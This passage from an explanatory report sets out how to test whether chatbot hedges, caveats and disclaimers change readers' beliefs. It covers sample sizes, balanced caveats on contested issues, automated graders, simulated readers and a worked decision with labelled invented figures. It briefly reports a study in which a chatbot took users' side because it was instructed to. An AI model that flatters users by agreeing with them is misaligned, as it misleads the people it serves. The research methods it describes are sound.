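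Guay and colleagues also want researchers to report belief in true and false claims separately. A hedge that lowers belief in false claims by 10 points and in true claims by 4 improves discernment by 6 points. A hedge that lowers belief in false claims by 6 points and doesn't change belief in true ones improves discernment by the same amount, but most developers would prefer the second result.

The company also records whether readers believe the wrong doses that the rule fails to mark. It should compare the results with those for the same doses in the groups that saw no hedges. Comparing them with results for the marked wrong doses would be misleading, because the model was more confident about the unmarked ones, which may also look more plausible to readers.

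Using many different answers also matters. A test in which ten thousand people read the same 20 answers could show precisely how the hedges in those answers affected readers, but not whether the rule works for other medicines. Guay and colleagues describe a standard analysis that allows for variation between claims as well as between people.

### Testing contested issues

The carbon tax test outlined earlier needs four groups. Side A supports the tax and side B opposes it:

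| Group | Claim for the tax (A) | Claim against the tax (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | It would cut emissions. | It would raise fuel bills. |
| A only | It would cut emissions, though economists disagree about how much. | It would raise fuel bills. |
| B only | It would cut emissions. | It would raise fuel bills, though economists disagree about how much. |
| Both | It would cut emissions, though economists disagree about how much. | It would raise fuel bills, though economists disagree about how much. |

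Everyone then rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. The effect of unevenness is:

*U* = average support in the A-only group − average support in the B-only group

If caveats weaken the claims they mark, *U* will be negative. Both groups read one caveat, so any general effect of reading cautious text cancels out. Comparing "both" with "neither" measures that general effect, such as whether caveats make people less willing to take a side.

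Keeping the facts the same is difficult because "economists disagree" is itself a fact. If economists disagreed only about emissions, the test would partly measure the effect of learning something relevant. The company can choose claims for which the caveat is equally true, or tell every group about both disagreements beforehand. It should also randomise which side comes first.

If readers talk to a live chatbot, the chatbot may change its arguments as well as its caveats. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the server never received information about which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it. A test of caveats within answers can guard against this problem by using fixed text or adding the caveats after the model has written its arguments.

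Real models are less uneven than this test. If a model puts caveats on a share *a* of side A's claims and a share *b* of side B's, a rough estimate of the shift in support is:

shift = (*a* − *b*) × *U* ÷ 2

If an answer puts caveats on 70% of one side's claims and 50% of the other's, a *U* of −2 points would mean a shift of only −0.2 points from that answer. This assumes that each side's caveats have equal effects and that the effects are additive.

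### How many readers are needed

*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials* gives the usual formula for comparing two groups:

*n* per group = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is δ, *z*₂ is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 2 points:

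*n* = 2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 2² = 2,450

The four groups together would need 9,800 people. Two points is a realistic target, since the warnings Orchinik and Rand tested reduced persuasion by about that much.

Asking for people's views beforehand, as Orchinik and Rand did, makes the test much cheaper. If the first answers have a correlation of ρ with the final ones, the sample size can be multiplied by (1 − ρ²):

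| Correlation between first and final answers | Readers per group |
|---|---|
| No first measurement | 2,450 |
| 0.5 | 1,840 |
| 0.7 | 1,250 |
| 0.8 | 880 |
| 0.9 | 470 |

Some researchers worry that people who have already stated a view will stick to it to seem consistent. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* compared designs in six studies and found that asking people for their views twice made estimates much more precise with little or no bias. But all six studies used convenience samples of people who often take surveys, so the result may not hold for other people.

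The company should also recruit extra people. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 8% to 12% of each group dropped out after assignment. At that rate, the company would need to start with nearly 1,000 people per group to end up with 880. It also has to check whether one group lost more people than another, since uneven losses could leave groups that differ in more than the caveats.

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A half-point effect would take about 14,000 people per group, even with a correlation of 0.8. A large AI company could run that test on its own users, but few outside groups could afford it. They can still learn something by testing extremely uneven caveats, as in the A-only and B-only groups, and scaling the result down.

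### Using software to count caveats

An automated grader can estimate how often a model hedges across a million answers, more than any panel of readers could review. Paired-prompt graders already compare answers about opposing political sides. But counting hedges gives "I think" and "I'm not sure, maybe" the same weight, although people in the trivia experiment relied on answers with "I think" far more often.

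Yeh and colleagues ask a language model to score how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100. To connect the scores to human judgement, they give the model hedging phrases with the average and spread of people's ratings. The score still doesn't measure whether readers believe the sentence.

The company could check a grader against about 40 caveats whose effects on readers' beliefs it has already measured. If the caveats that the grader scores as stronger also lowered belief more, the grader can help monitor similar wording. The company should hold back some caveats for a final check, and repeat that check when the grader, the model or the subject changes. A grader that works for caveats about doses may fail for concessions in political arguments, because a concession can make an argument more persuasive if the writer answers it.

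### Simulated readers

Replacing the readers with language models instructed to answer as particular kinds of people would cost even less. Some evidence suggests this could work. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology describes a study in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Across 70 experiments, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but systematically overestimated their size.

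The case for a caveat policy depends on how much caveats affect readers. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a briefing on simulated and real readers. The briefing described common persuasion strategies and reminded readers that a claim can use one and still be true. It improved the simulated readers' discernment by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale. Among 749 people divided between five briefings, the gain from this one was 0.23 points and not statistically significant.

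The human result doesn't prove that the briefing failed. The estimated effect was *d* = 0.15, which would take about 700 people per group to detect, and Guo and colleagues had roughly 150. But a developer who used only the simulation would have expected an effect more than five times as large as the best estimate from the human data.

Models also vary in how accurately they stand in for human readers. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used three models to repeat an experiment in which 522 people rated political headlines with or without AI credibility labels. The labels shifted all three models' ratings in the same direction as people's. They explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in a small Llama model's.

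Realistic answers are a poor guide to which simulation to trust. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a trial of messages about climate change. The three models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, far more than the 2-point effect in the calculation above. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best matched individual people's answers, the estimates of the effects got worse in eight of nine comparisons. These were older, cheaper models. Newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to show that they do.

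Testing factual caveats on simulated readers has another problem, because the model playing the reader may already have the right answer. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real ChatGPT users' replies with replies from models playing those users. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges to their views and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator running on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

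The simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant seemed to be right. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken claim, the simulated user pushed back 58.1% of the time, often correcting the claim it was supposed to believe. Real users pushed back 12.2% of the time. A simulated patient might likewise use the model's medical knowledge to reject a wrong dose, whether or not the answer included a hedge. Telling the simulator to use only what the user had shown reduced this tendency but didn't remove it. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators responded to disagreement more like real users, though they pushed back too often overall.

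Opinions are hard to simulate too. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and they took neutral positions too often.

Random assignment may not keep groups comparable when a model simulates the readers. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that changing the text of a treatment can also change the kind of person a model simulates. For example, a hedged answer might lead the model to simulate a more cautious reader. The paper suggests asking the simulated readers about something the treatment can't affect, such as their age. If their responses differ between groups, the model is simulating different kinds of readers in each group.

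Simulations can still help a company find confusing questions and choose which ten of 100 wordings to test on people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) support this exploratory use but warn against treating simulated results as evidence about people. They cite a comparison in which models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in humans.

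Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data. Suppose 10,000 simulated readers suggest that a hedge lowers belief by 9 points. The company then tests it on 1,800 people and simulates those same people. The simulation predicts a drop of 8 points, but the people show a drop of 4. One simple correction subtracts the error:

9 − (8 − 4) = 5 points

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models*, describe estimators of this general kind that stay unbiased while using predictions to improve precision. The improvement depends on how well the model predicts people's answers, and the company still needs a human sample.

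### Readers who skip, tire or forget

The company's main analysis should include people who never read the caveat. If a hedge lowers belief by 5 points among the 40% who notice it and does nothing to the rest, its average effect is 2 points, which is the effect the policy would have. Removing only the people in the hedge group who can't remember the hedge would make that group more attentive than the others and undo the randomisation.

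Attention checks can also make a caveat seem more effective than it is. Orchinik and Rand excluded 312 of their first 2,361 recruits for failing attention or bot checks. Such checks improve the data, but they also remove people who skip instructions, who probably skip warnings too. The test should include daily users as well as newcomers, since daily users may have stopped noticing warnings they see often.

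To find out whether a caveat's effect wears off, the company has to show the caveat for longer than one session. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model. The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI.

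An outside group could run a similar trial with a browser extension that adds or hides hedges in people's own chats. The trial should measure readers' beliefs near the start, at the end and about two weeks later. By then, some readers may remember a dose but forget the hedge that came with it.

The follow-up test should include new claims without caveats as well as the original claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced false beliefs but did not lastingly improve people's ability to tell true from false. Caveats might similarly help readers judge the claims they are attached to without helping them judge later answers.

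### Rare dangers and live trials

An average effect can hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million health answers a month, 100 of which recommend a dangerous combination of medicines. Suppose also that a warning reduces the share of people who follow that advice from 50% to 20%, and that one in ten who follow it suffers serious harm. The warning would then prevent about three serious injuries a month (100 × 0.3 × 0.1), but its effect on average belief across all the answers would be too small to measure.

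An ordinary trial would miss this benefit. Even if 3,600 people took part and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 1,200. A better test would show every participant a dangerous combination in a fictional case, measure how many would follow the advice, and use chat logs to estimate how often such answers occur.

A company can also randomise caveats among its real users, which lets it observe real decisions in very large samples. Removing a warning about a serious danger is hard to justify, because users might be hurt and a test with a fictional case could mostly answer the same question. Adding a new warning for some users raises fewer problems, as does removing a line that earlier tests suggest is useless. An independent reviewer should be able to stop the trial if one group starts to do worse. Some notices can't legally be removed, such as the notices EU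 law requires to tell people they are talking to an AI.

Consent is difficult in either case, because someone who learns that a trial is about warnings may read them more carefully. Researchers therefore often explain the details afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues obtained informed consent and university ethics approval, then told participants that the chatbot had taken their side because it was instructed to. A test that shows people wrong doses must also correct them. This conflicts with a delayed follow-up, since nobody should spend two weeks believing that a dangerous dose is safe. The follow-up can use fictional medicines or harmless facts instead.

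### From results to a decision

The invented company tests its dose rule on 3,600 people, 900 in each group. It has published these standards in advance:

- It will keep the hedge only if the 95% interval for the gain in discernment is entirely above 3 points.
- It will rewrite the rule if the hedge could raise belief in unmarked wrong doses by more than 4 points.
- It will cut the disclaimer if the interval rules out a gain in discernment of 2 points or more.

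| Average belief that the dose is right (invented) | Neither | Disclaimer | Hedge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right doses the rule marks | 70 | 69 | 58 | 57 |
| Right doses it doesn't mark | 79 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| Wrong doses the rule marks | 65 | 64 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong doses it doesn't mark | 68 | 67 | 70 | 69 |
| Discernment | 11.9 | 11.9 | 22.8 | 22.2 |

The hedge improves discernment by 10.6 points on average (interval 9.0 to 12.2). Belief in unmarked wrong doses rises by 2 points (0.2 to 3.8), a small implied truth effect that stays within the limit. The disclaimer changes discernment by −0.3 points (−1.9 to +1.3), so the company can cut it.

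The hedge still has to pass a test of reliance. Half of the doses in the experiment were wrong, but only 5% are wrong in ordinary use, so the company recalculates the results for 10,000 ordinary answers:

| Kind of dose | Answers | Change in share of readers who follow it | Change in number who follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 300 | −20 points | −60 |
| Wrong, not hedged | 200 | +2 points | +4 |
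| Right, hedged | 950 | −12 points | −114 |
| Right, not hedged | 8,550 | No change | 0 |

With the hedge, 56 fewer people follow a wrong dose and 114 fewer follow a right one. The hedge is worthwhile if following a wrong dose is more than about twice as bad as not following a right one. The company had decided in advance to count following a wrong dose as five times as bad, because many people who doubt a right dose will ask a pharmacist. By that weighting, the hedge prevents 280 units of harm (56 × 5) and causes 114, so it is worthwhile.

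The last row could change this decision because it covers so many right, unhedged answers. If people followed those answers 2 points less often, the cost would rise by 171, to 285, and the hedge would fail. The interval for that row runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points. At the worst end, the cost is 251, still below 280.

So the company keeps the hedge and removes the disclaimer from dose answers. It doesn't change its warning about dangerous combinations, because this experiment didn't test it. When it releases a new model, it checks again which doses the rule marks.
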